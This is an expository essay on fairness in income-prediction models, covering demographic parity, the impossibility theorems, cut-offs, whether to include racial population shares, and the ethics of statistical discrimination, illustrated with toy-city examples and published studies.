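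A model that knows only the tract can achieve demographic parity only by predicting the same income for both tracts. Suppose it predicts 65 for everyone. In version one, it underestimates A's incomes by 15 on average and overestimates B's by 15. In version two, where the model had been perfect, its prediction is now wrong by 12 for every resident.

Zhao proved a lower limit on this loss. Under demographic parity,

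E[|*Ŷ* − *Y*| | A] + E[|*Ŷ* − *Y*| | B] ≥ |E[*Y* | A] − E[*Y* | B]|

The two groups' average error sizes must add up to at least 30 in version one and 19.2 in version two. No algorithm or extra data can lower these minimums under the parity requirement, even if perfect prediction would be possible without it. However, error here is measured against recorded incomes, so if employers underpay B workers, some of it is a departure from unfair pay.

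### The impossibility results

A better-known conflict arose over COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The software's defenders replied that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate regardless of race. The two sides were using different fairness criteria, and a score can rarely satisfy both.

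Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that three fairness conditions can all hold in only two cases. If each score is the estimated probability that someone earns at least 60, the conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that the average score of high earners is the same in both groups, and that the average score of low earners is too. All three can hold only if the scores predict perfectly or the two groups have the same proportion of high earners.

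The reason takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *p* be the proportion of high earners in a group, *h* their average score and *l* the average score of low earners. Calibration makes the group's average score equal *p*, so

*ph* + (1 − *p*)*l* = *p*

In version one, 80% of A and 20% of B are high earners, which gives 0.8*h* + 0.2*l* = 0.8 and 0.2*h* + 0.8*l* = 0.2. If *h* and *l* are the same for both groups, the only solution is *h* = 1 and *l* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

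Chouldechova proved a related result for decisions made with a cut-off. In lending terms, let PPV be the proportion of approved applicants who are high earners, FNR the proportion of high earners refused and FPR the proportion of low earners approved. Then

FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a lender in version one had a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 10% in both groups. The formula gives an FPR of 90% in A and less than 6% in B, so nearly all of A's low earners would get loans but hardly any of B's. If two groups have different proportions of high earners but the same PPV, they can't also have the same FPR and FNR unless the lender makes no mistaken approvals. The COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed had the same structure, with reoffending rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

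In practice, small departures from each criterion may be acceptable. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets in which the impossibility results often overstated the practical trade-offs. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that the three conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the groups are nearly alike. A formula in *The Pokémon Theorem* helps reconcile these findings. It makes the minimum total violation proportional to the difference between the groups multiplied by the average error of the scores. If the groups differ by 10 percentage points and the average error is 0.3, the minimum is only 3 points. In version one, giving everyone in A a score of 0.8 and everyone in B a score of 0.2 produces an average error of 0.32. The groups differ by 60 points, so the minimum is 19 points.

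These results don't automatically carry over to predictions of income itself. Suppose everyone in group A earns 60, while half of group B earns 40 and the other half earns 80. A model that predicts 60 for everyone is calibrated in both groups and treats equal earners equally, even though its predictions are imperfect and the groups' incomes are distributed differently. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that the conflict returns if two other conditions also hold, namely that one group's share of the people at each income level rises or falls steadily with income, and that average predictions change by no more than actual incomes do.

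Both conditions are plausible for an income model. Predictions usually fall closer to the average than actual incomes do. Version one, for example, predicts an average of 70.8 for people who earn 90 and 59.2 for people who earn 40. If a model gave those averages in both groups, it would underestimate high earners by 19.2 on average and overestimate low earners by the same amount. Because most of A are high earners and most of B are low earners, the average error would be −11.5 for A and +11.5 for B, so the model could not be calibrated within groups.

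### How a cut-off magnifies a small gap

The blended estimates from the third section were 68 for the first tract and 62 for the second. Predictions then average 67.4 for A and 62.6 for B, a gap of only 4.8. A lender with a cut-off of 65 would approve 90% of A and 10% of B, and would make the same decisions even if the estimates were 65.1 and 64.9. With a cut-off of 60 it would approve everyone, and with a cut-off of 70 no one, so the 4.8 gap would make no difference to approvals.

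Real predictions are more spread out, but the effect remains when many of them lie near the cut-off. Suppose predictions follow a bell curve in each group, with averages of 66 and 64. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 in both groups, a cut-off of 65 approves 54% of one group and 46% of the other. If it is 2, the cut-off approves 69% and 31%. A sparse model tends to bunch its predictions together, so the same small gap in average predictions can produce a larger gap in approval rates.

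The choice of cut-off also affects research findings. For years, most studies of fairness with tabular data used UCI Adult, a dataset from a 1994 census survey in which the task is to predict whether someone earns over $50,000. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) found that this cut-off was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall but the 88th among Black people. A standard model was right for 85% of people overall and 91.4% of Black people. The higher accuracy for Black people is not necessarily an advantage, because guessing "under $50,000" for all of them would already be right about 88% of the time.

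Ding and colleagues reconstructed the original incomes and moved the cut-off between $6,000 and $70,000. This considerably changed both the size of the gaps between groups and the accuracy lost by removing them. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000, close to the median income at the time, than with one near $50,000. ACSIncome, which they created partly to replace the old dataset, keeps $50,000 as its standard cut-off, but they also supplied versions with other cut-offs.

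Giving each group its own cut-off can reduce gaps in decisions. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 1,000 models on ACSIncome with four racial groups, many of them using more elaborate fairness methods. They then adjusted the most accurate model's cut-offs by group to bring error rates closer together. At every level of inequality in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as all the others.

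Separate cut-offs require the lender to know each applicant's race, and they can't add information that the predictions lack. In version one, lowering B's cut-off to 50 would approve all of B's high earners, but also all of its low earners, who are 80% of the group.

### Approximate parity on California incomes

Exact parity may reduce accuracy more than a lender or public agency will accept. In *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026) studied the effect of letting the groups' predictions differ by up to a chosen tolerance. They used 207,019 records of California adults from the 2018 American Community Survey. The model predicted the logarithm of personal income from nine inputs, including age, education, occupation, working hours and sex. The researchers used race to define the groups and adjust the predictions, but not as a model input.

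The adjustment sorts each group's predictions from lowest to highest and compares the groups at each percentile. It then moves the two sets of predictions towards each other until the difference is within the tolerance. Everyone keeps their rank within their own group. Under exact parity, a white adult at the 70th percentile of white predictions gets the same prediction as a non-white adult at the 70th percentile of non-white predictions.

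Before adjustment, the average difference between white and non-white adults of the same rank was 0.1865 on the logarithmic scale, or about 20%. The table gives the model's *R*² for log income at four of the 30 tolerances tested.

| Difference allowed, relative to the original | *R*² |
|---|---|
| 100% (no adjustment) | 0.5817 |
| 97% | 0.5809 |
| 48% | 0.5787 |
| None | 0.5739 |

Exact parity lowered *R*² by only 0.0078, and allowing about half the original difference avoided about 61% of that loss. The loss is slightly overstated because much of the drop between the top two rows probably comes from converting predictions to ranks and back, a step the researchers skipped when no adjustment was needed.

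A simple case shows why the last part of the gap is the most expensive to remove. Suppose a model for version one predicted 80 for everyone in A and 50 for everyone in B. Exact parity would move everyone to 65, a change of 15 each, which adds 15² = 225 to the average squared error. Halving the gap would give predictions of 72.5 and 57.5 and add 7.5² = 56.25, a quarter as much. In general,

added squared error = A's population share × B's population share × (gap removed)²

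The same calculation shows that when the groups are unequal in size, the smaller group's predictions change more. If B were 10% of the population, the best common prediction would be 77, so A's predictions would fall by 3 and B's would rise by 27. The overall error would reflect little of B's change because few people belong to B. In one of Wang and colleagues' simulations with three groups, the smallest group's predictions moved almost three times as far as the largest group's.

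They also compared white, Black and Asian adults in California. At every tolerance, the largest difference was between Black and Asian adults, although about three-quarters of the sample was white. Comparing each group only with white adults would have missed it. Setting the tolerance to zero reduced the largest difference from 0.2789 to 0.0817 and lowered *R*² by 0.0099. Some difference remained because the researchers calculated the adjustment on one set of people and tested it on another.

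The results come from one state and one random split of the records. The model also treated the code numbers for occupations and other categories as quantities, which may have made it less accurate. More importantly, *R*² measures accuracy across everyone and does not measure how the adjustment affected loans or other decisions.

If the predictions for groups A and B move from 80 and 50 to 72.5 and 57.5, the gap halves, but a lender with a cut-off of 60 still approves all of A and none of B. In *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) compare this approach, which moves everyone's prediction a little, with one that achieves parity for some people and leaves the rest unchanged. In the example, the second approach could give half of each group a prediction of 65, so the lender would approve half of B. This would add twice as much squared error (112.5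 instead of 56.25), and people in the same group with identical data could get different predictions. Generali Lince and colleagues also warn that using estimated race when actual race is missing generally fails to achieve parity.

Even exact parity in predictions may leave a gap in how much people benefit. Suppose a fund divides one award between two people, one from each group, and measures each person's benefit as their income multiplied by their fraction of the award. If both have a predicted income of 50, parity splits the award equally. But if they actually earn 60 and 40, their benefits are 30 and 20. Osei tested a larger version of this problem on ACSIncome records. When measured with actual incomes, 34.4% of the original disparity in California and 35.7% in Texas remained after enforcing parity on predicted incomes. This remaining disparity could not be detected from the predictions.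 In simulations, adding more people made the remaining gap more consistent but no smaller.

### When each row is a place

An analyst who predicts the incomes of tracts can plot each tract's error against its racial population share. In the four-tract city from the previous section, the model that used rent alone had these errors:

| | Original first tract | New tract, mostly A | New tract, mostly B | Original second tract |
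|---|---|---|---|---|
| B share | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Actual mean income | 77 | 73 | 57 | 53 |
| Prediction | 77 | 65 | 65 | 53 |
| Error | 0 | −8 | +8 | 0 |

A line through the errors rises by 1 for every 10 percentage points of B share, so the model increasingly overestimates incomes as the share grows. *Predicting the Past* (2025) similarly plots the error in each estimate of historical property values in Cincinnati against the racial composition and income of the property's census tract. It also reports how the size of the percentage errors correlates with these two measures.

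When prediction errors are plotted against a group's population share, a flat trend line is weak evidence of fairness if the share is itself an input, because least squares guarantees a flat line for the data used to fit the model. Plotting the errors for new tracts provides a real test.

A flat plot can also hide poor predictions within one kind of area. Suppose a model of the four tracts used only the B share. It would predict 75 for both mostly-A tracts and 55 for both mostly-B tracts. The average error would be zero at each share, and the model would account for 96% of the variation in income, but its predictions wouldn't show which of the two mostly-B tracts was poorer. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (2023) found a milder form of this problem in its maps, which distinguished levels of wealth less well within urban areas and within rural areas than across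 a whole country. An aid agency choosing between villages would need to compare wealth within rural areas, where the maps did less well.

Some researchers sort areas by their majority group instead of plotting shares. *DemOpts* (2024) does this for predictions of COVID-19 cases in American counties, then tests whether average errors differ significantly between counties with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian majorities. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that errors are equal, especially if a category contains few counties. Majority labels also discard a lot of information. *FairDRL-ST* (2025) gives the example of an area where 45% of residents belong to the disadvantaged group, which this method would count as entirely advantaged.

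Yan and Howe (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Demand Prediction for New Mobility*, proposed two measures for predicting demand for shared bikes and rides. The region-based gap uses one label for each area, and the individual-based gap weights areas by how many members of each group live there. For mean incomes, the weighted average for group A is

Σ (residents × A's share × predicted income) ÷ Σ (residents × A's share)

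with the sums taken over all areas. The gap is this figure minus the same figure for B. In the original toy city, the region-based gap is 77 − 53 = 24 and the individual-based gap is 74.6 − 55.4 = 19.2. If the tracts were more mixed, with B shares of 0.45 and 0.55, the same line would predict incomes of 66.5 and 63.5. The region-based gap would be 3 and the individual-based gap only 0.3, although the actual gap between the groups in version one would still be 30.

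The individual-based gap is so small because its formula assigns everyone in an area the same value. This is fine for measuring what a tract-based model predicts for each group, but it gives a misleading estimate of the gap in actual incomes unless neighbours earn the same.

Errors have the same limitation. A tract's error is the average of its residents' errors, so overestimates for one group can cancel underestimates for the other. In version one, the model underestimates A residents of the first tract by 3 on average and overestimates their B neighbours by 24 more than that. The tract's error is

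0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 27 = 0

In the second tract it is 0.1 × (−27) + 0.9 × 3, also zero. Both tract predictions are exactly right, but across the city they underestimate A residents' incomes by 5.4 on average and overestimate B residents' incomes by 5.4.

*Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, the property-tax study from the first section, had this problem because it had no data on the race or income of individual homeowners. Its researchers caution that the lower assessments in areas with many Black residents could reflect the assessments of non-Black or wealthier owners there.

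## Does leaving race out make the predictions fairer?

A modeller with racial population shares could use them as inputs, drop them, or drop them along with anything that might stand in for them. The modeller could also fit the model with the shares and then give every place the same share when predicting. The table compares these four options for the four-tract city from the fourth section. Mean income in each tract, in thousands of dollars, is exactly 63 − 20*s* + *x*, where *s* is group B's share and *x* is the monthly rent in hundreds of dollars. The gap is the average for the two mostly-A tracts minus the average for the two mostly-B tracts.

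| | Original first tract | New tract, mostly A | New tract, mostly B | Original second tract | Gap | Average error size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual income | 77 | 73 | 57 | 53 | 20 | – |
| Use the share | 77 | 73 | 57 | 53 | 20 | 0 |
| Drop the share | 77 | 65 | 65 | 53 | 12 | 4 |
| Hold the share at its mean | 69 | 65 | 65 | 61 | 4 | 8 |
| Drop the share and rent | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 10 |

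In this city, every design that narrows the gap also makes the predictions less accurate. A lender with a cut-off of 60 refuses both mostly-B tracts if it uses the share and only one of them if it drops the share. It refuses no tracts under either of the other designs.

The effect reverses for grants, as in the third section. A council that gives grants to tracts with predictions below 60 reaches both poorer tracts if it uses the share, one if it drops the share, and neither with the other two designs.

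### Fitting with race and predicting without it

*Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposes the method in the fourth row of the table as an alternative to banning contentious inputs such as ZIP codes and credit scores. Banning such inputs can make predictions much less accurate. The paper illustrates the method with data from an American programme for predicting which unemployed people will need help finding work.

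The modeller first fits the full regression from the fourth section, which includes the share, then predicts with the same weights but replaces each place's share with the average share, *s̄*:

prediction = β₀ + β*ₛ*s̄ + β*ₓ*x

In the four-tract city the average share is 0.5, so the prediction is 53 + *x*.

Including the racial share when fitting the model keeps the weight on rent at 1, instead of the 3 it gets when the share is left out. This removes the proxy effect. Using the same share for every tract when predicting removes the direct effect, so two tracts with the same rent get the same prediction whatever their racial mix.

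A gap of 4 remains because rents average $1,400 in the mostly-A tracts and $1,000 in the mostly-B tracts. If redlining lowered rents in the mostly-B tracts, the predictions still include its effect. The method also does not correct recorded incomes that reflect unfair pay.

It also introduces errors that run in opposite directions for the two groups. If the full model was right, each prediction is now wrong by

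β*ₛ*(*s̄* − *s*)

which is −8 in the mostly-A tracts and +8 in the mostly-B tracts. The lender would approve people in the mostly-B tracts who earn less on average than it thinks, and some of them might struggle to repay.

Using the average share is partly a convention. Any other fixed share would rank the tracts in the same order but move every prediction up or down together. With a share of 0.9 for everyone, the predictions would be 61, 57, 57 and 53, and the lender would refuse three tracts instead of none. The average share keeps the overall mean prediction correct.

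### A comparison on New York court records

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) compared these designs by predicting whether criminal defendants in New York City would miss a court date. The data covered 264,379 cases of Black and white men whom judges had released before trial between 2008 and 2013. The 11 inputs other than race included age, the current charge, past convictions and the average income of the county where the arrest took place.

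They found that dropping race and everything correlated with it would have left no inputs, because all 11 were correlated with race. This standard is stricter than it may sound, because even very weak correlations are statistically significant in a dataset this large.

The simulations for the other designs released the half of defendants with the lowest predicted risk, then the lowest 70%. Of all the defendants, 76% were Black.

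| | Use race | Drop race | Hold race at its mean | Fit to white defendants only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Half released** | | | | |
| Black share of those released | 63.6% | 69.5% | 70.4% | 70.3% |
| Missed a court date | 8.35% | 8.38% | 8.40% | 8.42% |
| **70% released** | | | | |
| Black share of those released | 69.0% | 71.8% | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| Missed a court date | 10.13% | 10.20% | 10.23% | 10.29% |

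With half of defendants released, dropping race raised the Black share of those released by 5.9 percentage points, and Pope and Sydnor's method added only 0.9 more. In the four-tract city, each of those steps reduced the gap by 8. The results differ because rent was a strong proxy for the share, while the court records were a weaker proxy for race. When Yang and Dobbie dropped race, the weights on the other inputs barely changed. The largest change was for a drink-driving charge, which lowered the predicted risk by 7.2 points instead of 6.4.

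Small percentages can still affect many people. Yang and Dobbie estimate that, across the city and over the whole period, holding race at its mean would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants than dropping it, and led to 76 more missed court dates. Because the total number released is fixed, about 3,500 fewer white defendants would have gone free.

The data cover only people whom judges released. If judges used information missing from the records to identify and detain the riskiest defendants, the fitted weights could be wrong for those defendants. A lender has the same problem because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

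The last column comes from a variant called "minorities as whites", in which the modeller fits the regression to white people only, then uses those weights for everyone. The rationale is that police bias may distort the criminal records of Black defendants more than those of white defendants. An equivalent income model, fitted only to group A, would estimate what group B workers would earn if employers rewarded their schooling and experience at the same rate as group A's. That estimate could suit a recruiter looking for underpaid workers, but it would mislead a lender about what someone can repay now.

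When people make the final decision, dropping an informative input can also lead them to guess the missing information from race. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) cites research on "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Employers seem to have become less willing to hire Black applicants under these rules, probably because some used race to guess whether applicants had a record.

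### When the same input means different things

The designs so far give each input the same weight for everyone. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argued in *Algorithmic Fairness* that hiding race from a model can do harm when the same weight isn't right for everyone.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the example of a firm that predicts its salespeople's future sales from their managers' ratings. The ratings are informative for men, but the managers discriminate and give every woman the lowest rating. Suppose the firm employs equal numbers of men and women. Half the men have a high rating and sell 80 on average, the other half have a low rating and sell 40, and the women sell 60. A model that doesn't use sex predicts about 53 for everyone with a low rating, because that is the group's average, so it underestimates the women's sales by about 7. A model that uses sex predicts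 60 for them.

Including sex corrects for the managers' discrimination in this case because the discrimination affects only the input. If the firm also gave women worse sales territories, discrimination would affect the outcome too, and a model that used sex would learn to predict lower sales for women.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested their argument on college admissions. They used records of a nationally representative sample of American teenagers to predict how well each would do at college, then simulated different admissions policies. One model used race, another left it out, and a third used high-school records adjusted so that Black and white students had the same averages. For each model, they compared the percentage of admitted students who were Black with the percentage who went on to have a grade average below 2.75.

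The model that used race did best. With it, a college could admit substantially more Black students at the same academic standard than with the race-blind model, because it ranked students more accurately within each group and the college could then admit the top students from each. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a preference for fairness should change how a college uses its predictions, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group, but not how it makes them.

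In New York, by contrast, using race resulted in the fewest releases of Black defendants, because Yang and Dobbie applied a single cut-off to everyone and a higher predicted risk for Black defendants led directly to more detention. In the admissions study, the college could set its own target for each group. The case for including race therefore depends heavily on whether the user is willing and allowed to set separate cut-offs. A lender who adds race to an income model but keeps one cut-off of 60 would approve fewer Black applicants, much as fewer Black defendants were released in New York.

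Racial population shares are also less useful for this purpose than a person's own race. In an ordinary regression, a tract's share raises or lowers the prediction for all its residents by the same amount, so it can't improve the ranking of residents within a tract. It could only if the modeller let the share change the weights on individual inputs, so that a degree, for example, counted for more in some tracts than in others.

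The weights on inputs used to predict income seem to differ by race. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) predicted the income of full-time workers in each of the 50 US states and measured how much a single input reduced the error for white and for non-white workers. In Hawaii, age reduced the error about 3.5 times as much for white workers as for non-white workers. In the median state, it reduced the error only 0.61 times as much for white workers as for non-white workers. A single weight for age is therefore a compromise that tends to suit the larger group, and neither dropping race nor holding it at its mean would correct that.

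### Methods that hide the use of race

Some methods go further than Pope and Sydnor's by requiring equal or nearly equal approval rates across racial groups. They use race to check approval rates while fitting the model, but the finished model decides without it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, called these methods "disparate learning processes" and argued that they often treat people worse than using race openly would.

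They first proved that separate cut-offs are the most accurate way to reach a given level of parity. Suppose a lender wants to approve equal fractions of A and B with as few mistakes as possible. It does this by approving the B applicants who only just missed the cut-off and refusing the A applicants who only just passed it. Repeating this until the fractions match lowers B's cut-off and raises A's. Any other way of reaching the same fractions approves a weaker applicant in place of a stronger one from the same group.

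A model that can't use group membership has to rely on whatever reveals it. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants, half of them women. Past hiring had depended only on work experience, and men averaged about 11 years while women averaged 5. When they required a model to hire men and women at nearly equal rates without using sex, it gave weight to hair length. It rejected some short-haired women whom a model based on experience would have hired, and it accepted some long-haired men.

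Pope and Sydnor's method would probably avoid this result. Within each sex, hair length barely predicted past hiring, so a regression that included sex would give it almost no weight. But a large gap in hiring would remain, because men had more experience.

If the other inputs reveal race completely, hiding race achieves nothing, because a model could infer race from them and apply any rule it might have applied to race itself. These methods also give a modeller a reason to add inputs that reveal race and have no other use. The radio audience from the fourth section would suit this purpose perfectly, and a B resident who never listened to that station would lose out just as the short-haired women did.

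### Recent income models without race

Newer studies of income leave little doubt that large gaps between racial and ethnic groups remain in models' predictions when race is left out. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) used ACSIncome records for 195,665 people in California to predict who earned over $50,000. The nine inputs included education, occupation and place of birth, but not race. For each model, the table shows the largest difference between any two of five racial and ethnic groups in the percentage of people predicted to earn over $50,000.

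| | Accuracy | Largest difference between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 82.2% | 35.3 points |
| Logistic regression | 81.8% | 36.1 points |
| Random forest | 79.3% | 33.0 points |
| One small decision tree | 74.7% | 31.8 points |

All four models omitted race, and the worst reduced the difference only slightly. Wang and colleagues' initial 20% difference, described in the previous section, also came from a model without race.

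Much of the predicted difference was to be expected, because actual incomes differ too. In the California records that Osei used, white people earned $70,039 on average and Black people $50,985. A reasonably accurate model must reproduce some of that gap, whatever its inputs. These results don't show how much of the predicted difference comes from proxy effects and how much from differences in, for example, schooling. To separate the two, an analyst would have to refit the model with race included, then hold race at its mean when making predictions.

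Overall accuracy is a poor basis for that comparison. Osei's records cover 121,006 white people and 8,557 Black people. If each person's predicted income were simply their group's average, the predictions would have a standard deviation of about $4,700. If individual incomes had a standard deviation of $60,000, race would account for only about 0.6% of the variation. Adding or removing it could hardly change a model's overall accuracy, even though one group's average is 27% below the other's. An analyst who finds that dropping race barely changes accuracy may therefore still know little about how it affected the smaller group.

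The definition of race also affects the comparison. The standard ACSIncome inputs include a race code, but the survey records Hispanic origin separately. For models that use a person's group, *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) combined the two fields and classified everyone of Hispanic origin as Hispanic. Hispanic people were a third of the California records in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, so a test that added or removed only the standard race code would miss one of the state's main income differences.

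Dropping proxies as well would mean giving up some of the best inputs. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) examined how much each input contributed to a model's income predictions and whether those contributions revealed a person's group. Education was a strong proxy for group, and weekly working hours were a much weaker one. Removing education for this reason would lead to the problem described in the fourth section, where degrees distinguished B's high earners from their neighbours.

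### Replacing race with direct measures of circumstances

If racial shares predict well because they stand in for schooling, unemployment and so on, a modeller could measure those things directly. The largest recent test of that idea, *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, concerns home values and covers 26 million sales of single-family homes between 2018 and 2023, in 2,844 of the 3,007 American counties.

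County assessors estimate what each home would sell for, and the owner pays tax in proportion to that estimate. Assessors usually have less information than buyers, who can walk through a house before making an offer, so their estimates tend to fall too close to the local average. Suppose two homes sell for $100,000 and $300,000, but the assessor values them at $130,000 and $270,000. The owner of the cheaper home pays tax on 130% of its price, and the owner of the more expensive one pays tax on 90%.

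A property tax is regressive if it falls more heavily on cheap homes. One common measure takes each home's ratio of assessed value to sale price and divides the average of those ratios by the ratio of total assessed value to total sale price. Here the average ratio is 1.1 and the totals are equal, so the measure is 1.1, above the 1.03 at which assessors start to call assessments regressive. On a related measure, 98% of counties had regressive assessments. These fall more heavily on Black and Hispanic Americans, who are more likely to own cheaper homes. The study cites an estimate that they pay 10% and 13% more property tax, respectively, for the same public services.

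The researchers first compared counties' actual assessments and found that counties with more accurate assessments tended to have less regressive ones. They then built two models for each of 2,059 counties, one using only three facts about each home and the other using every available fact. The extra facts significantly changed both accuracy and regressivity in 908 counties, and in 907 of those, accuracy rose and regressivity fell.

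In the final test, which is the closest to the question of racial shares, the researchers used existing assessments in 1,619 counties to predict sale prices, with and without census figures for the surrounding block group. The figures included education, marital status, age, income, unemployment and the share of households receiving food assistance, but not race or ethnicity. Adding them significantly changed both accuracy and regressivity in 238 counties. Both improved in 229 of those, while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened. In the remaining 1,381 counties, at least one of the changes was too small to distinguish from chance.

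There is a mathematical reason why the two usually improve together. If the average estimate stays the same, then on a logarithmic scale

fall in regressivity ∝ rise in the variance of the estimates + fall in the mean squared error

Better information normally makes estimates both more accurate and more spread out, so both terms help. But greater accuracy can also make the property tax more regressive. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed their assessments four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. Successful appeals correct real errors, but mostly for people with expensive homes.

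Assessors had been overvaluing homes in areas with more than about 30% Black residents. The census figures lowered assessments there on average and made them more accurate. Facts about residents' circumstances corrected part of the error without racial data.

This is good evidence that a model can become more accurate and fairer to Black neighbourhoods without racial shares. It is weaker evidence that direct measures can fully replace the shares, because the study didn't compare the model with one that included race. Some of the census figures may also have acted as proxies for race, as rent did in the four-tract city.

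The result is harder to apply to predictions of income. Neighbourhood income was one of the census inputs, and it is probably among the most useful for predicting house prices. A model of tract income can't use it as an input, because income is what the model predicts. It has to rely on measures like schooling and unemployment, so adding a racial share can improve its predictions more.

Lower property assessments mean smaller tax bills, whereas lower predicted incomes would bring a neighbourhood more grants but fewer loans. The new assessments would probably be less fair under demographic parity, because they widened the gap between estimates for Black neighbourhoods and other neighbourhoods. They are fairer by the study's measure, which compares each estimate with a sale price.

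Sale prices can reflect discrimination. According to research that the study cites, appraisers value homes in majority-Black neighbourhoods at as much as 23% less than comparable homes elsewhere. Matching the tax assessment to the sale price at least keeps owners from paying extra tax on value that buyers won't pay for. An accurate prediction of unfairly low pay, however, benefits a worker only if somebody uses it to direct help.

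### Who misses out on aid

Governments in poorer countries often need to identify poor households without income records. Many use a proxy means test, which scores every household on things an official can check, such as its size or roof material, using a regression fitted to survey data. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use these tests to direct social programmes.

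Leaving ethnicity out of such a score could harm the people it is meant to protect. In the four-tract city, the council that dropped the share missed the new mostly-B tract because housing there costs as much as in a richer tract. A score without ethnicity would also miss members of any ethnic group who are poorer than their houses and possessions suggest, perhaps because employers pay them less or because they support relatives elsewhere. Holding ethnicity at its mean would make this worse, since that method by design overestimates the poorer group's income.

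Including ethnicity would reduce these errors on average. But two families of different ethnicities with identical houses and possessions would get different scores, and a poor family from the richer group could lose its place to a slightly less poor family from the poorer group.

Published comparisons of poverty scores with and without ethnicity are much harder to find than studies of the scores' general accuracy. The evidence on which places miss out is better. *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* simulated programmes that use satellite images to choose the poorest fifth of regions in a country. Depending on the country, the programmes missed between 29% and 46% of the regions that should have qualified. Programmes for rural areas alone missed between 27% and 62% of the poorest regions.

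In eight countries, including India, Mexico, Nigeria and Peru, the national programmes gave rural areas 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have received based on survey data. In the Philippines and the United States, rural areas received 2 to 3 points more. These errors probably also affect ethnic minorities that live mainly in the countryside, as many indigenous peoples do. But the maps were tested by place, and a rural average could hide a minority whose villages fare much worse than the rest.

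## Is it wrong to use racial shares even if they improve accuracy?

A lender could know that racial population shares make its income estimates more accurate and still have good reason not to use them. The lender can cite the improved accuracy to rebut the charge that it believes something false about a group, but many moral objections to using race don't depend on false beliefs.

### Statistical discrimination and prejudice

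Statistical discrimination means treating people differently by group because group membership helps predict something the decision-maker can't easily observe. The economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow developed the idea in the early 1970s. Gary Becker had earlier attributed discrimination to a distaste for certain groups, but in their theory employers without that distaste could still discriminate.

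In Phelps's version, the groups differ on average and employers know only a little about each worker. In version one of the toy city, A residents earn 80 on average and B residents earn 50 (in thousands of dollars). Suppose a lender there has a rough estimate of each applicant's income, and its predictions are most accurate when it weights that estimate and the group's average equally. If the estimate is 60, the prediction is 70 for an applicant from A and 55 for one from B. With a cut-off of 60, the lender approves the applicant from A and refuses the one from B, even though their individual estimates are the same.

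A lender who uses race only to estimate income would have no reason to consider it after seeing a payslip, but a prejudiced lender would still refuse the B applicant.

Statistical discrimination and prejudice are harder to separate in practice. According to Quartz, the economist William Spriggs sees the concept of statistical discrimination as an example of racism in economic theory, because it presents bigoted beliefs as the result of observation. Eidelson (2021) points out in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that stigma can also affect how people interpret ambiguous evidence. A regression is less vulnerable to this than an employer's hunch, because other people can check the weights. But the weight on a racial share can predict tract incomes well and still be wrong about how neighbours' incomes compare.

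A belief about a group may be true only because people act on it. Eidelson calls this the problem of self-confirming stereotypes and cites Arrow's work on it. Suppose two groups, A and B, start out identical. A training course costs 6 and qualifies a worker for a job that pays 10 more. Employers expect few B workers to have trained, so they overlook half of those who have. A trained B worker's expected gain is then only 5, less than the cost, so B workers stop taking the course, and employers' data accurately show that B workers lack training.

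A lender that uses a racial share also judges applicants by their neighbours' race, so a white resident of a mostly Black tract gets a lower prediction too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* describes a similar case, in which an employer fires a white employee for being married to a Black person. That is racial discrimination even though the employee is white. Living near Black people is a looser connection than marriage, but in both cases someone is disadvantaged because of another person's race. The encyclopedia's basic definition of discrimination, disadvantaging someone because of a trait, is morally neutral, so it doesn't settle whether the lender acts wrongly.

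### Judging people on their own record

Many people would say that applicants are entitled to a decision based on their own conduct and circumstances. A racial share mostly describes other people, so on this view it is not a fair reason to refuse anyone.

Beeghly (2018), in *Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals*, examines the complaint that people are not being treated as individuals through a 1965 protest in Philadelphia. Managers at a lunch counter had told staff to turn away troublemakers, and the staff refused to serve anyone who looked queer. In their leaflet, the protesters called for attention to how each person behaved. Their complaint would still have applied if young queer customers had been rowdier on average.

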